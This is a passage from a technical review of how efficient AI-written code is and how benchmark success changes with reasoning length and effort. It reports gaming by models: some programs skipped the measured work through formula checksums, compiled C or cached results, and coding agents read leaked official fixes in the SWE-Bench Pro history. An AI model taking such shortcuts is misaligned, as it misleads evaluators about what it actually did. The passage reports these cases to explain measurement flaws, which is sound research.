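| EvalPerf | 16 of 118 (14%) | 38 of 97 (39%) |
| Mercury | 11 of 256 (4%) | 44 of 228 (19%) |
| Total | 94 of 1,538 (6%) | 342 of 1,345 (25%) |

The new tests also widened the gaps between models. On the original tests, programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were significantly faster than the baseline in 150 tasks, compared with 80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On DeepSeek's tests, the numbers were 680 and 274. These tests may favor the models somewhat, because DeepSeek was given the baseline's code and told to choose inputs that slow down inefficient code. It could therefore target weaknesses in the baseline, but not in the models' programs.

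The 6.11% figure needs some caution. Nearly two-thirds of the tasks come from EffiBench, where the supposedly faster solution is code by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Huang and colleagues had already found that none of the correct programs by the GPT-3.5 versions they tested was faster than the reference. Le and colleagues tested only whether the second solution was faster, so the 94% without a significant difference includes any solutions that were clearly slower. There were probably many of these, because the test found so few small or medium effects. If the two programs in every pair had been equally fast, about 70 of the 1,444 pairs would have passed the significance test by chance, mostly with effects of that size, but only two of the significant results had effects that small.

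Without EffiBench, the figure is still only 7%. The result for ENAMEL is doubtful. Le and colleagues count 164 tasks and say the longest list in the tests for the triples problem has six numbers, whereas Qiu and colleagues kept 142 problems and wrote much larger tests. Le and colleagues may have run HumanEval's original tests rather than ENAMEL's. Their finding that small inputs can hide real improvements doesn't depend on which tests they ran.

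### PerfArena's protocol

Rua and colleagues measured more carefully than most. They started with 1,973 LeetCode problems and removed those where the median solution takes less than 10 milliseconds or where fast and slow solutions differ by less than 10 milliseconds. From the rest, they kept the 99 with the largest ratio between the running times of slow and fast solutions, 33 at each difficulty level. They added ten heavier programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a long-running comparison of programming languages.

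Only programs that pass a correctness check are timed, so a failed program lowers the model's pass@1 but doesn't affect its speed ranking. Comparing programs only within one language also matters, because speed differs so much between languages. On one of the heavier problems, the median Python program took 51 times as long as the median C++ program. If the languages were pooled, a model that failed more often in Python could appear faster, because fewer of its Python programs would be timed.

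The first few calls to a program are often slow because some languages compile code while it runs and the processor's cache doesn't yet hold the data. For LeetCode problems, the measuring code calls a solution repeatedly on the same input for 1.5 seconds. It ignores the first 30% of that time as a warm-up and divides the rest by the number of calls. For the heavier programs, Rua and colleagues discard the first complete run.

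They repeat each time measurement seven times on an otherwise idle computer. The repeats typically vary by 1.3% for the LeetCode problems and 2.8% for the heavier ones, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is about ±1.2% and ±2.6%. The interval for the difference between two averages is √2 times as wide, so two programs tie if they are within 1.7% of each other on LeetCode problems or 3.7% on the heavier ones. LeetCode's own timings would have been far less reliable. When Rua and colleagues submitted the same program five times, the longest time was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and in the worst case 8.5 times.

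To check whether one model's lead over another could be luck, the ranking is refitted 10,000 times, each time on problems drawn at random from the original set with repeats allowed. Each draw takes whole problems rather than single programs, because results for the same problem in different languages are related. This doesn't account for luck in how each program turned out, since each model gets only one attempt per problem and language.

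Some calls on the LeetCode problems last only microseconds, so constant factors may affect their timing more than complexity classes do. Repeating a call thousands of times makes its timing more precise but doesn't fix this, because the input stays the same size. The heavier programs avoid the problem because Rua and colleagues chose inputs that take about a second even in C++.

### Shortcuts

Some programs are fast because they skip the work that the benchmark is meant to measure. To find them, Rua and colleagues manually review any program at least twice as fast as the median of the others for the same problem and language. They found five shortcuts among the heavier programs.

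One, by Claude Opus 5.5, was for a problem where programs simulate the orbits of planets. The task called for Python, but the program compiled C code and called it from Python, which made it 64 times faster than the next fastest solution. The other four, by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-5.5, were for a problem where programs build many binary trees and print a checksum that depends on the number of nodes. A full binary tree with d levels below its root has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, so a program can compute the checksum by formula without building any trees. These four did so, and were 22 to 262 times faster than the fastest program that built the trees.

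Rua and colleagues excluded all five from the speed rankings but still counted them as correct. The tree problem is meant to compare how programs create and discard large numbers of objects, and a formula avoids that work. A user who just wants the answer might still be happy with any of the five.

The measuring method made another shortcut possible. In Java, C# and Python, the measuring code reuses the same solution object for every call, so a program that caches its results can solve the problem once and look up the answer on later calls. On one problem, a call appeared to take 31 nanoseconds in Java, compared with 2.5 microseconds in C++.

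A search through all 8,720 accepted LeetCode solutions found 31 that kept results between calls, all for the same three problems. The check for unusually fast programs had caught only 13 of them, because the median is also fast when most solutions to a problem use a cache. Rua and colleagues reran 30 of the 31 with a new object for each call. These typically became 30 times slower, while other solutions to the same problems slowed by about 1%. The caching solutions stayed in the published rankings because removing them didn't change which models led.

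A compiler may also delete a call if nothing uses its result, so the measuring code uses every result by adding it to a checksum.

Two other programs, Grok 4.6's Java and PHP versions of the planet simulation, were wrong because they placed Jupiter slightly off its correct starting position. The error was too small to fail the short correctness test, but it exceeded the tolerance after the 15 million steps of the timed run. Rua and colleagues found it only because they also checked the output at full size.

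### Choices for an evaluator

Wall time is the elapsed time that users experience, and it reflects both waits for memory and the speedup from using several cores. Measuring it reliably requires repeated runs on a computer running little else. Instruction counts work better on shared machines or for detecting differences of a few percent, as long as the programs being compared use memory and cores in similar ways.

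Test inputs have to be large enough for a better algorithm to run noticeably faster. But if all of them are large, most of the slower programs hit the time limit and can't be told apart, so ENAMEL has several levels of input size. Because random inputs can miss a program's worst case, Qiu and colleagues also had their expert add inputs designed to trigger it.

The number of runs should depend on the size of the difference that matters. If running times vary by 5%, two programs that run once each have to differ by about 14% before chance is an unlikely explanation. With 7 runs each, the threshold falls to about 5%, and with 30 runs to about 2.5%. A better complexity class can make a program hundreds of times faster on a large input, and one run is enough to detect a difference of that size. On an input as small as a list of six numbers, the difference would be hard to detect even with many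 runs.

Mercury and ENAMEL give incorrect programs a score of zero, which mixes correctness with speed. A model that solves 90% of problems with an average efficiency of 0.5 gets 0.45, and so does one that solves 50% with an average of 0.9. Reporting pass@1 separately and comparing speed only on problems that both models solved separates correctness from speed, but it can leave few problems to compare. In PerfArena, GPT-5.4 mini solved only 24 of the 70 combinations of heavy problem and language. Its estimated chance of beating another model was 31%, but the statistical tests couldn't distinguish its speed from the leader's.

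## How efficient is the code that models write now?

In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that programs by GPT-4 took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human reference solutions. Later work still cites the figure, including *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on the quality of generated code. But GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the ratio depends heavily on the reference solutions. On extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short Python exercises, Huang and colleagues found that generated code was about as fast as the references and sometimes faster. HumanEval's references are easy to match because they are slow themselves, as the ENAMEL results showed.

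A year later, *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu et al., 2025) compared models with human experts on contest problems in six languages. The most efficient model reached about 62% of human efficiency, which corresponds to taking roughly 1.6 times as long. The gap was larger in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript. Part of the gap may come from incorrect programs, which receive no credit in the EffiBench-X score as Kadam uses it.

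Few results compare the efficiency of code written by the models of late 2026 with that of code written by people. Of the major developers whose releases Kadam surveyed, only MiniMax had published a measurement of the efficiency of its models' code. The most detailed current results come from PerfArena, which compares models with one another.

### Running time in PerfArena

Rua and colleagues tested 13 models on PerfArena's LeetCode problems and heavier programs in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript, finishing their measurements on November 4, 2026. The models wrote 9,455 correct programs.

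GPT-6 Astra was the only model that no other model beat significantly in running time, energy or peak memory. The other models' programs took 1.14 to 1.61 times as long to run as Astra's on the LeetCode problems that both models in each comparison had solved, and 1.2 to 3.6 times as long on the heavier programs.

In the table below, the win rate is a model's estimated chance of writing a faster program than another model. The time ratio compares each program with the fastest one that any of the 13 models wrote for the same problem in the same language.

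| Model | LeetCode win rate | LeetCode time ratio | Heavy win rate | Heavy time ratio | Heavy programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 1.73 | 72% | 1.52 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 1.97 | 63% | 1.76 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 1.96 | 59% | 1.87 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54% | 2.10 | 44% | 2.29 | 97% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53% | 2.00 | 65% | 1.76 | 97% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53% | 2.10 | 61% | 2.15 | 31% |
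| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51% | 1.94 | 57% | 2.14 | 93% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 2.07 | 60% | 1.89 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47% | 1.90 | 31% | 5.02 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46% | 2.10 | 25% | 4.38 | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 2.37 | 39% | 2.50 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 2.32 | 29% | 3.91 | 79% |
| Grok 4.6 | 39% | 2.72 | 45% | 2.82 | 90% |

Even the leader, Astra, leaves a lot of room for improvement. Its LeetCode programs typically took 1.73 times as long as the fastest of the 13 available, so always picking the fastest would cut running time by about 42%. That gap is bigger than the one between Astra and the slowest model. Every model also wrote some of the best programs. Counting time, energy and memory together, the models' shares of the best LeetCode solutions ranged from 4.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 12.0% for Claude Fable 5.1.

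Some of this room may come from luck rather than from differences between models. Rua and colleagues sampled only one program per model for each problem and language, so they couldn't measure how much the speed of one model's code varies between attempts. If it varies a lot, the best of 13 attempts by Astra might be nearly as fast as the best of 13 models.

The reference set contains no human solutions, so a ratio of 1 means only that no other model did better. If all 13 models missed a faster algorithm for some problem, PerfArena wouldn't reveal it.

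The models' heavier programs differ much more in speed than their LeetCode programs do. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model, wrote LeetCode programs that took 1.23 times as long as Astra's, but its heavier programs took 3.61 times as long. On a typical LeetCode problem, the slowest correct program took only 2.12 times as long as the fastest in Python and 1.75 times as long in C#, even though Rua and colleagues chose problems where people's submissions vary widely in speed. Perhaps the models usually choose algorithms in the same complexity class, or perhaps many of the inputs are too small for a better class to make much difference, but we can't tell which from the timings alone.

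Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the time ratio fell from 2.32 to 1.97 on LeetCode problems and from 3.91 to 1.76 on the heavier programs. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, it fell from 2.07 to 1.73 on LeetCode problems and from 1.89 to 1.52 on the heavier programs. These ratios cover slightly different sets of problems because each model failed on different ones, but the drop for Opus on the heavier programs is probably too large to be explained by that.

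The best model also depends on the programming language. On LeetCode problems, Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest code in Python and PHP, and Astra wrote the fastest in the other five languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second in C++ but tenth in Python. About 75% of pairs of models ranked in the same order in any two languages, compared with the 86% or so that Rua and colleagues would have expected if language made no difference to the ranking.

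Energy use mostly follows running time, but the fastest program doesn't always use the least energy. It did in 64% of the LeetCode comparisons and 80% of the heavier ones. Some of the fastest programs in the heavier comparisons use both of the processor's cores, which shortens the run but draws more power.

The ranking on the heavier programs is less certain because it rests on only ten problems. Statistical tests separated 21 of the 78 pairs of models on these programs, compared with 42 on LeetCode. GLM-5.3 Flash formally ties with Astra for the lead, but it solved only 22 of the 70 combinations of problem and language. All the timings come from one computer with a two-core processor, and a program that splits its work among many cores might run much faster on a larger machine.

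### Memory

PerfArena found almost no difference between models in how much memory their code used. On LeetCode problems, each model won between 49% and 51% of its comparisons. On the heavier programs, only 5 of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly, and Astra's code used less memory in all five.

Rua and colleagues suggest that the language runtime, the software a program needs in order to run (such as the Python interpreter), may account for most of the memory used on LeetCode problems. Suppose the runtime takes 50 MB, one program needs 1 MB for its own data, and another needs 2 MB. The second program needs twice as much memory for its data, but its total use is only 2% higher, which PerfArena counts as a tie in Python.

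*BEST* looked at memory more directly. It tested 50 models and found that they often struggled to write efficient code and were especially weak at reducing memory use. The tasks are available in C++ and Python on Hugging Face, a site for models and datasets.

These results are compatible, because a weakness that all the models share would show up only in a comparison with experts' solutions. BEST makes that comparison, but PerfArena doesn't.

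One possible cause is that programming contests seldom require programs to save memory. Under the CSES memory limit, for example, a Python program could hold a list of about 14 million different whole numbers. If models learn from contest problems with similar limits, they get plenty of practice at writing fast programs but very little at reducing memory use.

### Writing programs in a required complexity class

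Chambon and colleagues tested whether 14 models from 2024 and 2025 could write code in a requested complexity class, which running times don't show. Their benchmark, BigO(Bench), uses the framework that infers a program's class from measured runs. It has three tasks. In the first, a model names the complexity class of an existing program. In the second, it writes a program that solves a contest problem and meets a complexity target. The third also asks for the program to be as fast as possible within the required class.

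For the second task, Chambon and colleagues used only targets that some human solution had met. The test set for time has 311 problems. Each has human solutions in at least two classes, and nearly all have exactly two. A model attempts each class separately. The three scores are the average over all targets, the score for the fastest class of each problem, and the share of problems where the model meets every target.

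In two-sum, for example, the targets might be O(n) and O(n²). A model that writes the hash-table program both times meets only the O(n) target. It gets 50% on the average score, 100% on the score for the fastest class, and 0% on the score for meeting every target.

The table below gives the results for one attempt per target. Each problem has two classes, so the column for the slower class is calculated as twice the average minus the score for the fastest class.

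| Model | Solved with no target | Average over targets | Fastest class | Slower class (calculated) | Every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra 253B | 80.0% | 33.5% | 51.8% | about 15% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 70.1% | 29.2% | 46.5% | about 12% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.0% | 29.1% | 43.5% | about 15% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 20.6% | 30.2% | about 11% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompt without a target | 30.3% | 12.1% | 19.0% | about 5% | 0.9% |

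Most of Nemotron's drop from 80.0% to 33.5% comes from targets that call for a slower program than the best one, rather than from a failure to write efficient programs. If Nemotron had ignored the targets and always written its solution in the fastest class, it would have solved 80% of the problems and met about half of their targets, for an average of about 40%.

These targets should be easy to meet. A programmer can turn an O(n) solution into an O(n log n) one by sorting the list and ignoring the result, but the models rarely did this. Chambon and colleagues found that reasoning models could recognize all the complexity classes of a problem's solutions, but tended to write the fastest version even when the prompt required a slower one.

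The score for meeting every target, which never exceeded 6.5%, therefore mainly measures how well models control complexity, and isn't evidence that they can't find fast algorithms. Few users want a deliberately slow program, but similar control could help someone who is willing to give up speed to save memory. Results for space targets were similar. Nemotron solved 77.7% of the problems with no target, averaged 30.4% over the targets, and met every target for 5.6% of the problems.

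The score for the fastest class is a better measure of efficiency. Nemotron solved 80.0% of the problems with no target but produced a program in the fastest class for only 51.8%. Measurement error could explain part of this gap. The framework's labels disagree with human experts on about one program in six, so a model that solved 80% of the problems and always met the target might score only about 67%. The remaining 15 points or so would come from programs that were too slow, or that no longer worked when the model tried to meet the target.

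In the third task, the prompt also told the model to optimize the running time as much as possible while staying in the required class. The share of problems where models met every time target then fell by 12% on average (in relative terms), probably because the instruction pushed models even further toward the fastest class. Chambon and colleagues put the loss at 30% for GPT-4o and o1-mini, but in their tables GPT-4o fell only from 4.3% to 4.2%. The largest losses were for Llama 4 Maverick, from 5.3% to 3.6%, and o1-mini, from 4.5% to 3.1%.

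The third task also measures how well the models reduce constant factors. For each target, the framework compared the multiplier on the fastest-growing part of each running-time curve with those of human solutions in the same class. On problems where six of the stronger models had all succeeded, the best of 20 attempts by Qwen3 32B beat 79.6% of human solutions, and the best by GPT-4o beat 70.9%. Over all problems, with failures counted as zero, the figures were 44.0% and 36.6%.

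This looks better than the 62% of human efficiency in EffiBench-X, but the comparisons differ. BigO(Bench) compares the best of 20 attempts with ordinary contest entries, written by people who had little reason to keep improving a program once it was fast enough. EffiBench-X compares models' code with code by human experts.

The BigO(Bench) scores reflect what models could do in 2024 and 2025, and models have become much better at programming since then. The problems come from a public dataset older than most of the tested models, so many of the models had probably seen solutions in several complexity classes during training. This makes their failure to produce the slower solutions more surprising.

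### Do more capable models write faster code?

Kadam tested 13 models that were current in October 2026 or had served as a fixed base for other experiments. They included Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and leading Chinese open models. Kadam measured capability as the share of recent programming contest problems that a model solved in one attempt. For the newer models, the problems came from contests held after July 1, 2026.

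More capable models wrote code that was easier to maintain and more secure. The correlation with capability was −0.96 for the density of maintainability issues and 0.97 for a test of secure back-end programs. Capability was hardly related to efficiency, with correlations of 0.22 for the EvalPerf score and 0.15 for Mercury's Beyond score.

Individual models' scores show how weak the relation is. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 66% of the contest problems, while gpt-oss, an older open model from OpenAI, solved less than 28%. But on EvalPerf, Opus scored 78.1 and gpt-oss scored 79.4. The EvalPerf paper had already reported in 2024 that larger models didn't write more efficient code.

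In PerfArena, GPT-6 Astra solved the most problems and also wrote the fastest code. But Rua and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.59 between a model's share of correct programs and its win rate for speed, both on LeetCode problems and on the heavier programs. Neither correlation remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

With only 13 models, correlations are also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around Kadam's 0.22 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, which includes PerfArena's 0.59. The evidence is compatible with either no relation between capability and speed or a fairly strong one, but it rules out a relation as close as the one for security.

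The difficulty of the tests probably matters too. EvalPerf and Mercury consist of short, well-known exercises, and a weak model may have learned the standard fast solution to many of them. That could also explain why GPT-5.4 mini was close to Astra on LeetCode problems but far behind on the heavier programs. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 wrote slower code than Astra, even though they cost more than twice as much per correct LeetCode program.

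### Speeding up existing software

Much performance work is speeding up existing software. In repository-level benchmarks, a model works as an agent that explores a project's code, finds what makes a given task slow, and edits the relevant files. These benchmarks compare the model's change with one that a human expert made to the same project.

Kadam lists three such benchmarks from 2025. GSO has 102 tasks in several languages, SWE-Perf has 140 in Python, and SWE-fficiency has 498 in Python. All three compare the agent's improvement in running time with an expert's. If the expert cuts a program's running time from 10 seconds to 2, and the agent cuts it from 10 to 4, the expert has made it 5 times as fast and the agent 2.5 times, so the agent has achieved half the expert's speedup. SWE-fficiency also runs the project's unit tests to check that the software still works. SWE-Pro, a 2026 benchmark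 with 102 tasks, measures peak memory as well as time.

More capable models do much better on these tasks. Kadam measured capability by success on DeepSWE, a set of 113 general programming tasks in repositories. Across the 13 models, DeepSWE success correlated at 0.95 with the GSO score and 0.98 with the SWE-fficiency score. Even with so few models, the confidence interval for the GSO correlation is about 0.84 to 0.98.

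Three older open models inflate these correlations somewhat. They solved only 10% to 18% of the DeepSWE tasks and scored near the bottom of every agent benchmark, which widens the range of scores. But the same three were also among the 13 models compared on short exercises, where no clear relation appeared.

In the short exercises, a model only has to write one function, and nearly every model can write one that works. In the repository tests, an agent has to understand a large body of code, find the slow part and change it without breaking anything else. A model that can't do this gets no speedup, however much it knows about algorithms. The high correlations may therefore come mostly from skill at making working changes to large projects.

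Kadam's results on short exercises also measure something different, the speed of the code that models write by default when given an ordinary request for a program. On GSO and SWE-fficiency, the whole task is to make the software faster. A capable model may be able to write much faster code than it usually does.

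## What do curves of success against compute or reasoning length show?

A completion curve plots the share of tasks a model solves against its limit on compute or reasoning tokens, or against the amount it actually uses. Nearly all published curves measure correctness, so they help in choosing how long a model should think but don't predict how fast its programs will run.

### Four ways to make a curve

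Capping the chain of thought gives the most detailed curve. In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) interrupted the open model Qwen3.5-9B after every 2,048 tokens of thinking, added the words "The final answer is", and let the model fill in an answer. Each forced answer takes only about 48 extra tokens, so one long chain can provide a point for every cap below its length. The method requires access to the chain of thought, which OpenAI's customers don't have. Lorup also found that answers at a chain's natural end are right more often than forced answers at the same length, so the method understates what a model can do with short chains.

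Customers can instead run the same tasks at each reasoning effort setting, but a setting such as "high" isn't comparable across models, because the same label can stand for different mechanisms. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a thinking budget by interrupting the chain of thought.

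Researchers can also sample more answers per task instead of lengthening the reasoning, and plot pass@k, or the accuracy of the most common answer, against total tokens. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that voting among several answers was a better use of compute than simply raising the thinking budget.

Finally, developers can train several copies of a model to write chains of different lengths, with each copy giving one point on the curve.

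### Why long chains look worse than they are

Sorting a model's answers from a single run by chain length and comparing their accuracy gives misleading results, because the model writes longer chains for hard problems. In the invented example below, a model attempts 100 easy and 100 hard problems.

| | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 81 of 90 right (90%) | 10 of 10 right (100%) |
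| Hard problems | 2 of 10 right (20%) | 36 of 90 right (40%) |
| All problems | 83 of 100 right (83%) | 46 of 100 right (46%) |

Long chains succeed more often than short ones on both easy and hard problems, but much less often overall, because nine in ten long chains are for hard problems.

On most of the benchmarks in Lorup's data, which come mostly from mathematics and science, accuracy fell as chains got longer, and chains that reached the length cap were the least accurate. Yet raising the cap made the same model more accurate. Difficulty and length are also linked in programming, where *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025) reports that all three models it examined used far more tokens on hard problems than on easy ones.

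Shorter chains still tend to do better when several chains for the same problem are compared, which removes the effect of difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest chains beat the longest by up to 34.5 percentage points. Lorup found a smaller difference. Among 387 pairs of chains with one right and one wrong, the shorter chain was right 60% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 65%).

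Even this doesn't mean that cutting the long chains short would have helped. A chain may be long because the model began with a bad approach and kept trying to repair it, and stopping early would leave that approach in place. Measuring the effect of length requires varying how much the model is allowed to think while keeping the tasks the same, as caps and effort sweeps do.

Capping runs can also produce a misleading curve if the curve leaves out unfinished runs. In *GAMEASG-BENCH*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents write 47 small browser games and limited the number of turns DeepSeek-V4-Flash could take.

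| Turn limit | Runs finished | Games solved | Solved, of finished runs | Solved, of all 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 15% |
| 60 | 32 | 13 | 41% | 28% |
| 120 | 47 | 18 | 38% | 38% |

Among finished runs, success fell as the turn limit rose, probably because the agent could finish only the easier games within 30 turns. Across all 47 games, success more than doubled.

### Slope, plateau and decline

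The slope of a completion curve is the number of extra tasks solved for a given amount of extra thinking. Many curves plot tokens on a logarithmic scale, which can make later gains seem to need fewer extra tokens than they do. Suppose a model solves 50% of its tasks with 4,000 tokens each, 60% with 8,000 and 70% with 16,000. These points form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but the first gain of ten percentage points takes 4,000 extra tokens per task and the second takes 8,000.

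A plateau may come from the tasks rather than the model. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 earned full marks on two software tasks at all five effort levels, so extra effort could not raise its score. On one task, the cost still rose from $1.00 at low effort to $2.71 at high.

Lorup's accuracy curve leveled off within the cap of 32,000 tokens on a broad set of problems, but was still rising on 1,276 harder ones. Letting the 213 unfinished chains continue to 80,000 tokens solved 32 more problems. By contrast, *OpenCodeReasoning* describes models that often failed to finish hard programming problems within 16,000 tokens but did no better with 32,000. Some repeated the same steps until they ran out of tokens.

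Success can decline for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. Longer chains fill up a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. They can also exceed limits set by the evaluator. In one benchmark that Sun and colleagues used, a run that costs more than $5 counts as a failure even if the software works, which penalizes high effort. With few tasks, a small decline may also be due to chance.

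### Models trained to different lengths

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) provide the most careful evidence of a real decline in their ICML paper, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train three small open models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, and also trained the smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on programming. Within each of these four settings, they changed only the control on length and kept the training data and number of training steps the same.

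Nohara and colleagues compared five methods for training the smallest model on mathematics. Two had no length penalty and differed in how they averaged the training signal over tokens. The other three used different formulas to favor shorter correct answers. In the remaining settings, the researchers used one method with a length penalty and one without. They varied the strength of the penalties to produce models with different average answer lengths.

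Accuracy often rose with length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with a penalty got 24.7% right with answers of about 6,600 tokens. The version without a penalty got 19.5% right with answers of more than 12,000 tokens. The smallest model's accuracy peaked at an intermediate length on all four mathematics benchmarks and on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP+.

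Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception. Among its versions with a penalty, accuracy peaked on three of the four mathematics benchmarks, but the version without a penalty matched or slightly beat that peak.

Nohara and colleagues considered two explanations for the decline. Longer thinking might lead a model to settle on the wrong answer more often, or the model might still favor the right answer but give other answers more often than before. To separate these explanations, they sampled many answers to each problem and grouped identical ones. They treated programs as identical if they produced the same outputs on a set of test inputs, even if their code differed. The largest group is the mode.

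Mode accuracy is the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct. Mode leakage is the share of samples that fall outside the largest group, averaged over problems:

mode leakage = (1/N) × Σ (1 − share of samples in the largest group)

where N is the number of problems. In the invented example below, two versions of a model each answer two problems ten times.

| | Medium-length version | Long version |
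|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 9 right, 1 wrong | 6 right, 4 different wrong answers |
| Problem 2 | 3 right, 6 with the same wrong answer, 1 with another | 5 right, 5 different wrong answers |
| Accuracy of single samples | 12 of 20 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Mode accuracy | 1 of 2 (50%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| Mode leakage | 25% | 45% |

The long version is less accurate on any single attempt, but its most common answer is right for both problems. Nohara and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where mode accuracy kept rising at lengths where single-sample accuracy had leveled off or fallen. Mode leakage also rose at those lengths. For Qwen3-4B-Base, leakage grew steadily with length. For the two smaller models, it was lowest near the length with the best single-sample accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths. Samples also scattered when answers were very short, but the most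 common answer was then often wrong.

The best length therefore depends on how many samples a user can generate. For a single answer, the medium-length version performs better and uses fewer tokens. The long version may do better when there are enough samples to take a vote, but 16 samples of 12,000 tokens each add up to 192,000 tokens. Voting on programs also requires running every sample on test inputs, though not knowing the correct outputs.

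The AIME gap is only about one and a half problems out of 30, so the main evidence for a peak is that it recurs across benchmarks and methods. Averages above 12,000 tokens are close to the 16,000-token training limit, and answers cut off by a limit could explain part of the decline. The models are also far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. Each point on these curves is a differently trained model, so a decline doesn't mean that cutting a long-thinking model's chains short would improve its results, and Lorup's capped model usually did worse.

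### Effort sweeps on software tasks

Zhang and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash on their 47 games at three effort levels. A game counted as solved only if it passed every required check. The tokens per solved game in the table are the total reasoning tokens for all 47 games, including failures, divided by the number solved.

| Effort | Games solved | Core checks passed | Reasoning tokens per game | Tokens per solved game |
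|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 71.7% | 37,699 | about 253,000 |
| High | 19 | 82.7% | 138,232 | about 342,000 |
| Maximum | 18 | 86.7% | 189,210 | about 494,000 |

Low effort uses the fewest tokens per solved game, but it leaves 40 of the 47 games unsolved. For someone who needs more games solved, the number of extra tokens per additional solved game matters more. Going from low to high effort solved 12 more games, using about 394,000 extra tokens for each. Going from high to maximum effort used 2.4 million more tokens in total and solved no more games.

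The drop from 19 to 18 is far too small to count as a decline, since the agent tried each game only once. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same model at maximum effort in a different coding tool, it again solved 18 games, but only ten of them were among the original 18. The share of core checks passed kept rising up to maximum effort, so the curve is best read as a plateau.

Mehta (2026), in *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation*, found a much steeper curve. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly built the same web application, a shared board for discussing a finished project. The share of runs that met all 14 criteria on the first try rose from 5 of 18 (28%) at high reasoning effort to 16 of 18 (89%) at extra-high. The number of corrections a person had to request fell from 16 to 3, while the median cost rose by only 9% to 29%, depending on the setup.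 Most failures at high effort happened during installation or startup.

The scores after corrections rose only from 41.0 to 41.8 out of 42. A curve of these scores would look like a plateau, even though the extra effort saved a lot of human work.

The gain also depended on the instructions. In 12 further runs with a short prompt asking for a polished design, only 1 of 6 was perfect at each effort level. Including those runs, the totals are 6 of 24 and 17 of 24 perfect runs. Every run built the same application, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software.

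Without any added tool or design prompt, median output was about 46,000 tokens at high effort and 45,000 at extra-high, but perfect first tries rose from 2 of 6 to 6 of 6. A curve of success against tokens would be almost vertical. Effort settings can evidently change how a model works without making it write more, so comparing them doesn't always test the effect of reasoning length.

Sun and colleagues found a larger change in behavior when they tested eight models on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in existing software. The project history available to the agents sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. The researchers then removed the history, restricted internet access, and ran the tasks again.

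| Model | Original: low to extra-high effort | Corrected: low to extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% to 77.3% | 59.1% to 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% to 72.7% | 50.0% to 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% to 84.1% | 47.7% to 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% to 79.5% | 56.8% to 50.0% |

For these four models, much of the original slope seems to have come from the models finding the answer rather than working it out. Other models still scored higher with more effort after the correction. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, went from 54.5% at low effort to 72.7% at maximum. With 44 tasks and one run each, every percentage in the table is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction.

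On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna improved with each increase in effort, from 49.4% at low to 70.8% at extra-high. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high, where it failed eight that it had solved at high and solved five that it had failed. Sun and colleagues later ran a different set of tasks four times and found that such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. Sol's eight failures are therefore weak evidence that extra effort makes a model worse at particular tasks.

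The extra cost of more reasoning is much clearer. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high. Turning reasoning off didn't always save money, though. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as runs at low effort and made an average of 21.5 model calls, compared with 5.4.

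*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in agents that operate a desktop computer. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote more than twice as many tokens at medium effort as at low effort, but it needed 32.5 steps instead of 56, and its average time per task fell from 492 to 268 seconds. For agents, a curve of success against total cost or time can therefore look very different from one against reasoning tokens.

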